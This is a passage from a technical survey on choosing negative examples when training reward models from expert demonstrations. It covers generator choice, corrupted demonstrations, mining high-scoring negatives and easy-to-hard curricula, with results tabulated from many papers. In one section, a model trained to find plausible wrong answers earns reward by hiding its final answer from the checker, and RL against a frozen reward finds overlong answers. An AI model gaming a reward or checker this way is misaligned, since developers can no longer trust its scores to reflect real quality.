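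So a small model can supply useful negatives, at least when the positives come from larger models in the same family. Such models share a tokenizer, training data and many tendencies, which should keep the cue gap small. In that respect the design is closer to Sun and van der Schaar's winning dataset than to GPT-4 against GPT-2. However, these models date from early 2023, and a difference in quality that was instructive then may be trivial for a policy now.

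In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy using answers from a 3-billion-parameter model as the preferred ones and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. Both models were weaker than the policy. On a suite of 11 benchmarks, the trained policy matched Tülu 3, an open model that started from the same base but relied on much stronger supervisors, including GPT-4o.

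They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on weak answers can make a model worse even when training on the pairs makes it better. So the improvement can't have come from imitation, and the rejected answers must have contributed to it. In terms of the two-feature example, a useful pair needs a quality gap that is large relative to the cue gap, but neither answer has to be good. This gives a developer whose expert writes very differently from the policy a reason to add pairs from two related models. It doesn't show that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would make a good generator against GPT-4 demonstrations, where the cue gap would be much wider.

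*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), seems to suggest the opposite. They studied the quality of the preferred and rejected answers separately, in theory and in experiments, and concluded that the quality of the preferred answers largely determines the outcome, while that of the rejected ones has limited influence. This matches Sun and van der Schaar's results, where changing the positives made a large difference and changing the negatives made hardly any.

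But the finding is about DPO, and the paper's explanation for it doesn't carry over well to a separate reward model. The paper shows that DPO comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers when the policy generates its own answers during training. A policy can learn from a good answer alone, but a separate reward model can't, because its loss depends only on how the two sources of answers differ. The generator should therefore matter more for a reward model than for DPO, though no experiment here measures both on the same pairs.

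Finally, in *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had language models of many sizes check answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers caught weak generators' errors more readily than strong generators' errors. They were judging correctness and had no reason to guess who wrote an answer, so weak models' errors seem to be easier to detect regardless of any cues about which model wrote them.

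For a reward model, this means that a weak generator's mistakes soon have large margins and lose their weight in training, while a strong generator's mistakes keep theirs. Training on a weak generator's mistakes may also be poor preparation for judging a strong generator's, which are the kind a good policy makes. Both points are predictions, because Zhou, Xu and colleagues didn't train reward models on either kind of mistake.

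The table sets out the evidence for each generator when the positives are expert demonstrations:

| Generator | What the contrast can teach | Evidence on the resulting reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Fluency, staying on topic and other things that most capable models already do | No direct test in these experiments. Kim and colleagues got a useful reward from small models' answers, but against larger models of the same family |
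| Base model | Everything that fine-tuning would change, together with the expert's habits | Sun and van der Schaar: 19.3% win rate on Harmless at N = 50. The same negatives worked well against SFT answers, at 80.5% |
| SFT model | The mistakes that remain after fine-tuning, together with any habits of the expert that the model couldn't copy | Sun and van der Schaar: 16.7% with a frozen reward. Zeng and colleagues report a useful reward when they retrained it against the current policy |
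| Strong third-party model | Subtle mistakes, together with differences in style between two strong models | No direct test in these experiments of how such a reward ranks a weaker policy's answers |

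## Do constructed or mined hard negatives help?

A developer with only one generator can still make the negatives harder by writing mistakes into the expert's answers or by choosing carefully among many answers from the generator. For the egg prompt, changing "six" to "ten" in the demonstration produces the same hard negative that the SFT model wrote.

### Demonstrations with mistakes written in

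Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine such edits with a change in how they label the policy's answers. Their method, R-AIRL, works on problems with a short final answer. To keep the reward model from learning style, they don't sort the solutions by author alone:

- The positives are the demonstrations, plus any policy solution that reaches the same final answer as the demonstration for that problem.
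- The negatives are the policy solutions that reach a different answer, plus corrupted copies of the demonstrations.

A hypothetical example shows how this weakens source cues. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with one demonstration, one policy solution and one corrupted demonstration, and 40 of the policy solutions match the expert's answer.

| Answers used as negatives | Positives among solutions in the expert's style | Positives among solutions in the policy's style |
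|---|---|---|
| All policy solutions | 100% | 0% |
| Only policy solutions with a different answer | 100% | 40% |
| Those, plus corrupted demonstrations | 50% | 40% |

With the full recipe, a solution's author is a poor predictor of its label, but this depends on the policy's accuracy. If 90% of the policy's solutions matched, its writing style would become a sign of a good solution.

Fanconi and colleagues corrupted demonstrations from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by flipping plus and minus signs, shifting numbers by small random amounts, or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic fields) and MedReason (medical exam questions), they asked a ChatGPT model to write a plausible argument for each wrong option in the format of the correct solution. These arguments could carry ChatGPT's habits of wording, which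 would give the reward model a new cue to where a text came from. The risk is smaller on MedReason, because ChatGPT wrote those demonstrations too.

The reward model outputs a probability D_t at each token t of a solution, based on the problem and the text so far. Training maximises

mean over positives of (1/T) × sum of m_t log D_t + mean over negatives of (1/T) × sum of m_t log(1 − D_t),

where T is the number of tokens, and m_t is 1 at tokens that count and 0 elsewhere. Fanconi and colleagues tried counting only the last token, every fifteenth token, and every token. The reward is the logit, as in the basic classifier. Tokens that don't count take the reward of the next one that does, and the solution's reward is the average over its tokens. After 250 warm-up steps, they alternated three updates of the reward model with one GRPO update of the policy.

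### Where R-AIRL beat fine-tuning and where it didn't

The policies were instruction-tuned models that their developers hadn't trained specifically for reasoning. The table gives the share of test problems each policy solved at the first attempt. The version of R-AIRL shown counts only the last token and was the most stable. The last column gives results from reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker.

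| Task | Policy | SFT | R-AIRL | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
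| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL led in seven of the nine cases, but only its GSM8K leads are clear. The other four leads are at most 1.7 points, and each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly two points either way. SFT led in the remaining two cases, both with Llama3.1-8B. Its 3.9-point lead on MMLU-Pro is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but its 1.9-point lead on MedReason could be. Counting more tokens didn't put R-AIRL ahead with Llama on either task, and counting every token reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K to 38.4%.

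Even the GSM8K leads are hard to interpret, because the comparison doesn't include the instruction-tuned models before training. Cai and colleagues found that fine-tuning made a 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse at mathematics. If something similar happened on GSM8K, part of R-AIRL's lead comes from avoiding that decline.

Fanconi and colleagues separated the effects of relabelling and corruption in a test on Qwen2.5-3B. They started without matching final answers, then added matching, and then added the three kinds of arithmetic corruption. AUC here is the chance that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one.

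| Reward model's training data | Policy accuracy | Gain from reranking | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer matching | 31% | 4 points | 0.62 |
| Answer matching | 56% | 8 points | 0.77 |
| + altered numbers | 58% | 10 points | 0.78 |
| + swapped numbers | 56% | 15 points | 0.84 |
| + flipped signs | 56% | 18 points | 0.85 |

Almost all of the improvement in the policy came from answer matching. The corruptions didn't change the policy's accuracy, but they made the reward model much better at choosing among the policy's answers. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 without matching to 0.47 with matching and 0.54 with all the corruptions, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. This is the best direct evidence that constructed negatives can shift a reward away from source cues, although it covers only one small model on arithmetic.

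### Answer matching uses the same information as a checker

Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as needing no external verifier. But on these tasks, comparing the policy's final answer with the expert's is close to what an answer checker does. The checker did better in all nine cases, so a developer who only wants a better policy on such problems could reward matching answers directly. Neither the comparison nor the direct reward works for open-ended prompts, because two good answers to "How do I apologise to a friend?" may end in different words.

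A learned reward model still has the advantage that it can score answers to new problems for which nobody has a solution. With R-AIRL's own policies, choosing the solution the reward model scored highest out of 16 beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 combinations of policy, task and token counting. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, needs no reward model and was often just as good. With 16 GSM8K solutions from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the reward model raised accuracy by 11.3 points and voting by 15.6. For Qwen3-4B, the reward model did slightly better, raising accuracy by 10.3 points compared with 8.7 for voting.

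They also tested whether the reward drops where a solution goes wrong. They took correct solutions, planted one error in each, and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. For Llama3.1-8B, the sharpest fall came within seven tokens of the error in 86.1% of cases, about 30 percentage points above chance. But the planted errors were altered operators and numbers, much like those used in training, so the result doesn't show how well the reward model would locate other kinds of mistakes.

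### A wrong final answer as the contrast

Negatives can also sharpen the labels for individual steps of a solution, as Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, show. A process reward model scores each step, and developers often label the steps by finishing the solution several times from each point and counting how many attempts succeed. Lee and colleagues replace most of that work with a few probabilities. For a question q and a step s, the label is

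[log p(right | q, s) − log p(right | q)] − mean over wrong answers of [log p(wrong | q, s) − log p(wrong | q)],

where p is a language model's probability of giving that final answer. They sample four wrong answers from the model. If it keeps answering correctly, they make wrong ones by changing an operator or a sign.

Two invented steps for the egg prompt show what the subtraction does. The step "The answer should be a number of minutes" might raise the probability of "six minutes" from 0.3 to 0.6 and that of "ten minutes" from 0.15 to 0.3. The right answer alone would give a label of log 2, or 0.69, but the wrong answer gains by the same factor, so the full label is zero. A second step, "A yolk is firm after nine minutes", might then raise "six minutes" from 0.6 to 0.8 and lower "ten minutes" from 0.3 to 0.1. Its label is 0.29 + 1.10 = 1.39, mostly because the wrong answer became less likely.

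The experiment supports this. A reward model trained on labels that used only the right answer had an AUC of 0.419 for separating correct steps from incorrect ones, which is worse than guessing. Labels that also used the wrong answers raised the AUC to 0.765. Using the reward model to choose the best of eight solutions solved 41.6% of 500 mathematics problems with the first model and 50.4% with the second.

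One wrong answer worked about as well as four, and gave the highest accuracy on the mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues suggest that averaging over more answers dilutes the hardest one with easier ones. Producing the labels took 84% less time than with the usual repeated attempts. The labels require the right final answer, so the method, like R-AIRL, suits problems that have one.

### When edited successes don't resemble real failures

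A reward model trained on constructed negatives may handle only the mistakes that its developers thought to construct. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue this about robots in *Position*. One of the reward models they tested, ReWind, learns from videos of successful runs and from versions of those videos that its developers shuffled or otherwise altered. Its training target rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a successful run and stays at 0 for an altered one.

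Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot runs. When the task was picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs the way people did. Agreement fell as the tasks became more complex, to 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, while ReWind's reward keeps rising. Tian and colleagues say this happens because altering a successful run can't reproduce the failures that occur when a robot reacts to its own earlier mistakes.

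These results don't establish that synthetic negatives caused the decline, because the other two models declined as well without using them. Those models are GPT-5 with a prompt and a fine-tuned model that estimates progress. Tian and colleagues didn't retrain ReWind on real failures. They only added examples of failure to GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions hardly helped. Videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and videos with a reward for each moment raised it by about 10% on the hardest ones. Tian and colleagues also ask for better synthetic failures to complement real ones.

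The concern still applies to text. Flipping a sign produces a local error in an otherwise sound solution, but a policy's own bad answers may misread the question, leave out a warning or follow a poor plan in correct steps. Edits like sign flips will not produce those errors. R-AIRL uses both edited solutions and the policy's own wrong ones.

### Mining hard negatives from many samples

Mining finds hard negatives among answers that the generator actually writes. In its general form, a developer

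1. samples N answers to each prompt from the generator
2. scores them, and the demonstration, with the current reward model
3. picks one or more by rank, or by how close they come to the demonstration's score
4. audits the picks and removes any that are as good as the demonstration
5. retrains the reward model on the rest, then returns to the first step, because the scores have changed.

Mining can only use answers that appear in the sample. The same is true of reweighting by exp(r/β), which is a softer version of mining. With the rates in the egg example, eight answers from the SFT model have a 94% chance of including the fluent ten-minute mistake.

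Here are eight invented answers from an SFT model, ranked by a reward model that gives the demonstration a score of 2.0. The last column is the weight σ(−m) each pair would have in training.

| Rank | Answer | Score | Compared with the demonstration | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boil it for six minutes, then cool it in cold water straight away. | 2.4 | As good | 0.60 |
| 2 | Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water. | 1.8 | Worse: firm yolk | 0.45 |
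| 3 | Six minutes in boiling water. | 1.5 | Slightly worse: doesn't stop the cooking | 0.38 |
| 4 | Nine minutes in boiling water, then peel it. | 0.9 | Worse: firm yolk | 0.25 |
| 5 | Three minutes in boiling water, then cold water. | 0.6 | Worse: runny white | 0.20 |
| 6 | That depends on how you like your eggs. | −0.5 | Worse: no answer | 0.08 |
| 7 | Boil the egg until it is done. | −1.5 | Worse: no time given | 0.03 |
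| 8 | Eggs are a good source of protein. | −3.0 | Worse: off topic | 0.007 |

If a developer always used the top answer as the negative, training would lower the score of good advice, and that answer would have more weight than any other. The second answer is the best negative here because it trains the reward model to treat ten minutes as too long, and it has more than 60 times the weight of the last answer. Answers from the middle of the list also train the model on cooking times, but with about half the weight of the second. The last answer only trains the model to prefer answers about boiling, which it already does.

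A developer would only need to read the top two answers to discard the first and keep the second. A developer who can't audit the answers could use the fourth-ranked one, which loses some of the signal but lowers the risk of punishing a good answer.

### Why the top answer is also the riskiest

The top-scoring answer is the most informative negative if it is worse than the demonstration, but it is also the answer least likely to be worse if scores correlate with quality at all.

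Suppose that the quality of the generator's answers follows a normal distribution and that the demonstration lies one standard deviation above their mean. Then 16% of the generator's answers are false negatives. If scores are also normally distributed, the share among the top-scoring picks depends on how well the scores correlate with quality:

| Correlation of score with quality | Random pick | Top of 8 | Top of 64 |
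|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.16 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 38% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 65% | 97% |

PARED's best-of-16 results implied a correlation of roughly 0.16, and at that level taking the top answer adds little risk. At 0.9, the top answer of 64 is almost always as good as the demonstration. Mining the top answer therefore becomes riskier as the reward model improves and as N grows. Using the lowest-scoring answer is much safer. At a correlation of 0.5, only 3% of the lowest-scoring answers out of eight would be false negatives, but most would be too easy for the reward model to learn anything from them.

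The benefit also shrinks as the reward model improves, as it did with reweighting. In the two-feature example, the gaps are 3 on the cue and 1 on quality. If the reward model has learned only the cue, the top-scoring answer out of eight has an average cue gap of about 1.6, and the top-scoring answer out of 64 has one of about 0.7. The quality gap stays at 1 in both cases.

Once the reward has its best weights of 3 and 1, using the highest-scoring of eight answers as the negative reduces the gaps to about 1.65 and 0.55 but leaves their ratio unchanged. The negatives are therefore harder but no better at revealing quality. Mining should help most early in training, when the scores depend mainly on cues.

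### What happens as N grows

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, measured how the choice of rank affects training, though in a different setting. They sampled up to 200 answers per prompt from a policy, scored them with an existing reward model, and trained the policy on pairs of its own answers with DPO. The usual practice is to prefer the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest-scoring one. With this method, results did not improve steadily as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, and they got worse with an instruction-tuned Llama model.

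To find out why, they marked seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations σ above and below it. For each of four models, they trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 policies in all. The best rejected answer was usually at μ − 2σ, and the best preferred answer was at μ + 2σ or the maximum.

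For the instruction-tuned Llama model, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points better than pairing the two extremes. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%. No pairing made a policy worse than it was before this training.

If the scores are normally distributed, the best choice, μ − 2σ, is roughly the fifth-lowest of 200 answers, while the lowest averages about 2.7σ below the mean. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which Xiao and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. We would also expect this result if the worst answers are easy to recognise for uninteresting reasons.

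For practical use, they suggest taking the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one and the highest-scoring of all N as the preferred one. The rejected answer then stays equally hard as N grows, while the preferred one improves. With this rule, increasing N helped up to a point. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2σ below the mean. This suggests the rejected answer's exact position in the score distribution matters less than avoiding the extremes.

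This doesn't show that top-scoring answers make bad negatives for a reward model. In these experiments, the preferred answer is the one with the higher score. When two answers score almost the same, their order may be mostly error, and the policy learns that error. With demonstrations, the preferred answer comes from the expert, so training on a high-scoring negative that really is worse corrects the reward model. Xiao and colleagues kept their reward model fixed, so their experiments couldn't measure how much such corrections would help.

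### Searching for answers the reward model overrates

Ranking 64 samples finds only mistakes that the generator makes fairly often. A developer can go further and train a model to produce wrong answers that score highly. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, did this for mathematics and called the results plausible negative samples. They first trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used GRPO to train a separate model with a reward that depends on both the answer and the reasoning:

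- A wrong answer in the proper format earns 1, plus a bonus for a high score from the reward model and another for reasoning that a language model judge rates well.
- A right answer in the proper format earns only the judge's bonus.
- An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

In one example from Di and colleagues, the reward model scored a correct solution at 3.21, an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13, and the trained model's wrong solution at 3.34. If the reward model were itself trained on these pairs, the pair with the ordinary wrong solution would have a margin of 6.34 and a weight of 0.002. The pair with the trained model's wrong solution would have a margin of −0.13 and a weight of 0.53, about 300 times as much. In the samples they classified, ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, while the trained model's plausible ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within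 a coherent argument.

Di and colleagues didn't retrain the reward model on these answers, however. They used them as the rejected answers in DPO, with the policy's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The table compares this with DPO on ordinary wrong answers, starting in both cases from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning with an answer checker. Each figure is the average of the seven published benchmark scores. (The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the total of seven scores by eight.)

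| Policy | Before DPO | DPO, ordinary wrong answers | DPO, plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible negatives did better than ordinary ones for all three policies, but they improved on the starting policy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Much of their advantage comes from ordinary negatives making the policy worse, especially the 3-billion-parameter model. The 2.03-point gain that the abstract reports for Qwen2.5-7B matches the gap to a different baseline, a policy fine-tuned on wrong solutions.

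The most useful result for anyone mining negatives is that DPO made the model worse when either of two requirements was removed from the search reward. With the full reward, DPO raised an untrained Qwen2.5-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the requirement that the answer be wrong, the average fell to 27.0, because the search could return correct solutions, which DPO then taught the policy to avoid. Without the format rule, it fell to 31.5, because the search could earn reward by hiding the final answer from the checker.

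A developer with only demonstrations doesn't have that checker. Searching only for the highest score would return a mixture of overrated answers and good ones. Picking the top-ranked sample has the same problem, but a search optimizes the score much harder. Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward is already such a search, and in the PARED experiment it found the overlong answers.

### What each method needs to know

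These methods differ most in how they establish that a negative is worse:

| Method | Positives | Reason to think the negative is worse | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL, by Fanconi and colleagues | Demonstrations and matching policy answers | A different final answer, or a deliberate mistake | Reward model and policy |
| Step labels, by Lee and colleagues | The right final answer | Comparison with the right answer | Reward model for steps |
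| ReWind, tested by Tian and colleagues | Demonstrations by robots | Someone altered a successful run | Reward model |
| Selection by rank, by Xiao and colleagues | The policy's high-scoring answers | A lower score from an existing reward model | Policy |
| Plausible negatives, by Di and colleagues | The policy's correct answers | Comparison with the right answer | Policy |

Of these experiments, only R-AIRL and ReWind use demonstrations as positives, and only R-AIRL does so for text. None of them mines the top-ranked answers as negatives against demonstrations, audits them and retrains the reward model on the remaining answers. The case for doing so rests on the arithmetic of the loss and on these related results.

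For open-ended prompts, where checking final answers can't identify bad responses, corrupting demonstrations is the easier method to start with. Adding a factual error to a good answer nearly always makes it worse, while a high-scoring sample may be good. The developer still has to check that each edit makes the answer worse. For example, changing "cold water" to "iced water" in the egg demonstration would create a false negative.

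## Does it help to go from easy negatives to hard ones?

A developer who has both easy and hard negatives can train the reward model on the easy ones first and the hard ones later, which is called curriculum learning. This could help because a new reward model may not be able to learn much from a subtle comparison. It may need to learn that answers about boiling eggs beat answers about protein before it can learn that six minutes beats ten. However, easy negatives may teach it a source cue first, and the resulting large margins leave little gradient for learning anything else.

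To test a curriculum, a developer needs a score that ranks pairs by difficulty, a schedule for moving through them, and a control run that uses the same pairs in random order. Without the control, any improvement might come from better pairs rather than from their order.

### Difficulty scores disagree

Developers have ranked pairs by the size of the generator, the reward margin, a judge's rating of the quality gap, and the training loss. The pairwise loss falls as the margin grows, so loss and margin give the same ranking if they come from the same model at the same time. The other scores can disagree with them and with each other, as three invented negatives for the egg prompt show:

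| Negative | Generator | Margin | Quality gap, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six minute in boil water and cold water." | Small model | 3.0 | 2 |
| "Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." | SFT model | 0.2 | 6 |
| The expert's advice, reworded under a heading | Strong third-party model | 4.0 | 0 |

Each score gives a different order from easy to hard:

- By generator size: small model, SFT model, strong model.
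- By margin: strong model, small model, SFT model.
- By quality gap: SFT model, small model, strong model.

A curriculum based on margins would first train the reward model to penalize headings, while one based on the judge's ratings would start with cooking times. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids relying on one score by placing pairs on a grid with two measures of difficulty, and it compares several routes through the grid. Results were best when the model's own progress determined the route.

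### The last stage can decide the result

Suppose a developer trains the linear reward from the two-feature example on an easy generator and then on a hard one, reaching the optimum each time. The easy generator has gaps of 3 on the cue and 1 on quality, and the hard one has gaps of 0.2 on the cue and 0.6 on quality.

| Order of training | Reward's correlation with quality |
|---|---|
| Easy pairs, then hard pairs | 0.95 |
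| All pairs shuffled together | about 0.7 |
| Hard pairs, then easy pairs | 0.32 |
| Hard pairs only | 0.95 |

Going from easy to hard pairs beats both other orders, but the easy pairs contribute nothing, because the final weights depend only on the last stage. To tell whether the easy pairs help, a developer therefore also needs a run on the hard pairs alone. Real training usually stops before the optimum and keeps some of what was learned in earlier stages, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

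Developers often lower the learning rate during training, which complicates this further. If it falls linearly to zero, the first quarter of the run gets 44% of the total step size and the last quarter only 6%. An easy-to-hard order then gives the hardest pairs so little influence that it is close to removing them.

### A direct test on reward models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, tested the order of training on separate reward models. They had a language model answer each prompt in three ways: with no extra guidance, with guidance towards a good answer, and with guidance towards a bad one. They then trained the reward model in four stages of equal size:

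1. answers guided to be good against answers guided to be bad
2. unguided answers against answers guided to be bad
3. answers guided to be good against unguided answers
4. pairs of unguided answers, with preference labels from LLaMA-3.3-70B.

In the first three stages, the labels depend on how the answers were generated, much as they depend on who wrote the answers when training on demonstrations. In the second and third stages, GPT-4o disagreed with 11% to 15% of the labels when a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the answers, and with 1% to 3% when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote them.

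Lin and colleagues then trained policies with these reward models. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answers to the base model's, averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation:

| Reward model's training | Gemma, 2B | LLaMA, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, easy to hard | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| The same stages, shuffled | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| The same stages, hard to easy | 79.3% | 81.0% |
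| Unguided pairs only, no curriculum | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| Unguided pairs only, sorted by the reward model's margins | 87.7% | 90.0% |

Shuffling the stages lowered performance by about seven points, and reversing them lowered it by about twelve. But Lin and colleagues shuffled whole stages rather than mixing individual pairs throughout, so a shuffled run could still end with a long block of easy pairs.

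The last two rows come closer to that control because both use the same kind and number of pairs. Sorting raised the win rate by 4.7 points for Gemma, 2.3 for LLaMA and 1.7 for the larger Qwen model. Sorting with an outside 70-billion-parameter reward model changed it by +4.0, −0.7 and 0 points. The benefit of order alone may therefore be smaller than seven points, though unguided pairs also span a narrower range of difficulty. Results for individual tasks varied by up to four points between runs.

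Ending on hard pairs doesn't fully explain why the curriculum did better. The version in the fourth row used only the kind of pair in the last stage, and four times as many of them as the curriculum did, but it still did worse. Another version moved gradually from the first kind of pair to the last without the two middle stages, and reached only 86.0% for Gemma and 88.3% for LLaMA. The middle stages may have helped by adding moderately difficult pairs or by replacing some of the noisier labels.

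The exact difficulty score seems to matter less. When Lin and colleagues sorted the full mixture by either reward model's margins, the average win rates were within about three points of those from the four fixed stages. Sorting by the reward model being trained takes more computation, equivalent to scoring the whole dataset 2.25 times, because the model rescores the remaining pairs as it learns.

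Their score used the absolute difference between the two rewards, so it didn't reflect which answer scored higher. A pair that the reward model confidently gets wrong therefore counts as easy and may appear early. In training on demonstrations, such a pair could contain either a valuable hard negative or a false negative.

### Curricula in DPO

Curry-DPO (2024), an earlier method for preference pairs, used a simpler scheme. It starts with four answers to each prompt, ranked by people or GPT-4. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the policy first learns to prefer the best answer to the worst, then to the third-best, and finally to the second-best. With demonstrations, the equivalent would be to keep the expert's answer as the positive and take negatives first from a weak generator, then from a stronger one.

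Curry-DPO also replaces DPO's reference model with the latest policy after each stage. DPO measures its implicit reward relative to the reference, so each replacement resets every pair to a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. A comparison with ordinary DPO would therefore test the reference updates as well as the order of the negatives, unless the control run updates its reference on the same schedule. A separate reward model has no equivalent reset when it moves to harder negatives.

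Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, used a curriculum to train small Llama models to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but unsupported claims. They took the negatives from two existing datasets of invented answers and scored them with MiniCheck, a model that estimates how well a text supports a claim. They treated false answers with higher scores as harder. On MedHallu, a medical dataset, the average score was 0.303 in the easy group and 0.391 in the hard one, so the groups weren't far apart.

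Training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 0.499 to 0.759 on MedHallu, but only from 0.726 to 0.753 on the other dataset, HaluEval. (F1 combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of flagged cases that are correct.) These gains reflect DPO itself and the carefully chosen negatives as well as the curriculum. Pandit and colleagues also report that their curriculum did better than random selection, but random selection can change which pairs the model sees as well as their order.

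### Focusing on what the reward gets wrong

Failure-aware inverse RL is closer to training on demonstrations. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the reward behind a model trained with reinforcement learning to be less toxic. They paired its answers with the base model's and always treated the base model's as worse, so the trained model served as the expert and the base model as the generator. They used 20,000 pairs for each model family.

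Their reward adds two parts. One learns from every pair, while the other learns only from failures, meaning pairs whose margin falls below a threshold. The loss is

loss on all pairs + λ × (loss on a sample of failures + ½ × squared size of the second part's weights).

The loss on failures is also stricter, with a larger margin or a steeper logistic function. The factor λ starts at 10 and shrinks during training, so the failures dominate early on.

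Patel and colleagues describe the schedule as moving from clear errors to subtle ones. In the version that finds failures by margin, the share of pairs it counts as failures falls from 20% to zero over 100 rounds. If the scores stayed fixed, this would move from subtle errors to clear ones, because a smaller share keeps only the pairs with the lowest margins. The failures become subtler only if training corrects the worst errors faster than the share shrinks.

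The table compares rewards trained with the logistic loss on answers from Pythia-410M. The distance is STARC, which compares the learned reward with the true one after removing differences in scale and offset, and a lower distance is better.

| Reward | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse RL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found by margin | 0.922 | 0.822 |
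| Extra weight on failures found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

In Patel and colleagues' results, the version without labels had a larger distance than ordinary inverse RL, although they write that it had the smallest. It got better at telling the two models' answers apart while its scores moved further from the true reward. This could happen if some low-margin pairs were false negatives, since a margin doesn't show whether the base model's answer is worse. The toxicity labels do show this, and using them improved both measures.

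The version without labels still learned something about toxicity. It correctly classified about 82.5% of 10,000 comments with human labels, compared with 77.0% for ordinary inverse RL. A reward can classify comments well even if the distances between its scores are wrong, but those errors matter more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N. In a further test, a 360-million-parameter model trained with a failure-aware reward gave toxic answers about 6% of the time, compared with 9% with the ordinary reward and 4% with the original toxicity reward.

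None of these comparisons keeps the extra weight on failures while removing the easy-to-hard progression, so we can't tell whether the order caused the gains. Focusing on failures doesn't always help. When few pairs contrasted a toxic answer with a non-toxic one, the failure-aware reward was no better than the ordinary one and sometimes slightly worse.

DR-IRL uses difficulty as a weight and leaves the order alone. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, trained seven reward models on demonstrations of safe refusals, one for each category of harmful request. They then trained a policy with GRPO and multiplied each update by a difficulty factor. One part of this factor depends on how similar the policy's answer is to the demonstration:

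σ(1 − similarity) / σ(average of 1 − similarity in the category).

If similarities lie between 0 and 1, this ranges from 0.68 to 1.46. The other part comes from the reward margins and is the same for every prompt in a category.

A policy answer that looks nothing like the demonstration gets more weight. That answer is probably an easy negative, but the prompt may be hard for the policy, since the policy's answer is so far from the expert's. Cheng and colleagues call the heavily weighted examples easier in one passage and say in another that their method concentrates on the most challenging cases.

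Adding the difficulty factor raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 0.892 to 0.936. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 0.596 to 0.880, a surprisingly large gain given how little the similarity factor can vary. Both results come from training the policy after the reward models are finished, so they don't show whether a reward model learns better from easy negatives first.

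### Dropping the hardest pairs

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) argues that examples beyond a model's capacity harm training and that developers should remove them entirely. In experiments with four SFT models on a public set of preference pairs, training on difficult examples lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The paper measures difficulty by validation loss, the loss on pairs that the model hasn't trained on.

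This finding is about which pairs to use, and it can be true even if an easy-to-hard order helps with the remaining pairs. To separate the effects of filtering and ordering, a developer would need four runs: all pairs shuffled, all pairs in order, the filtered pairs shuffled, and the filtered pairs in order.

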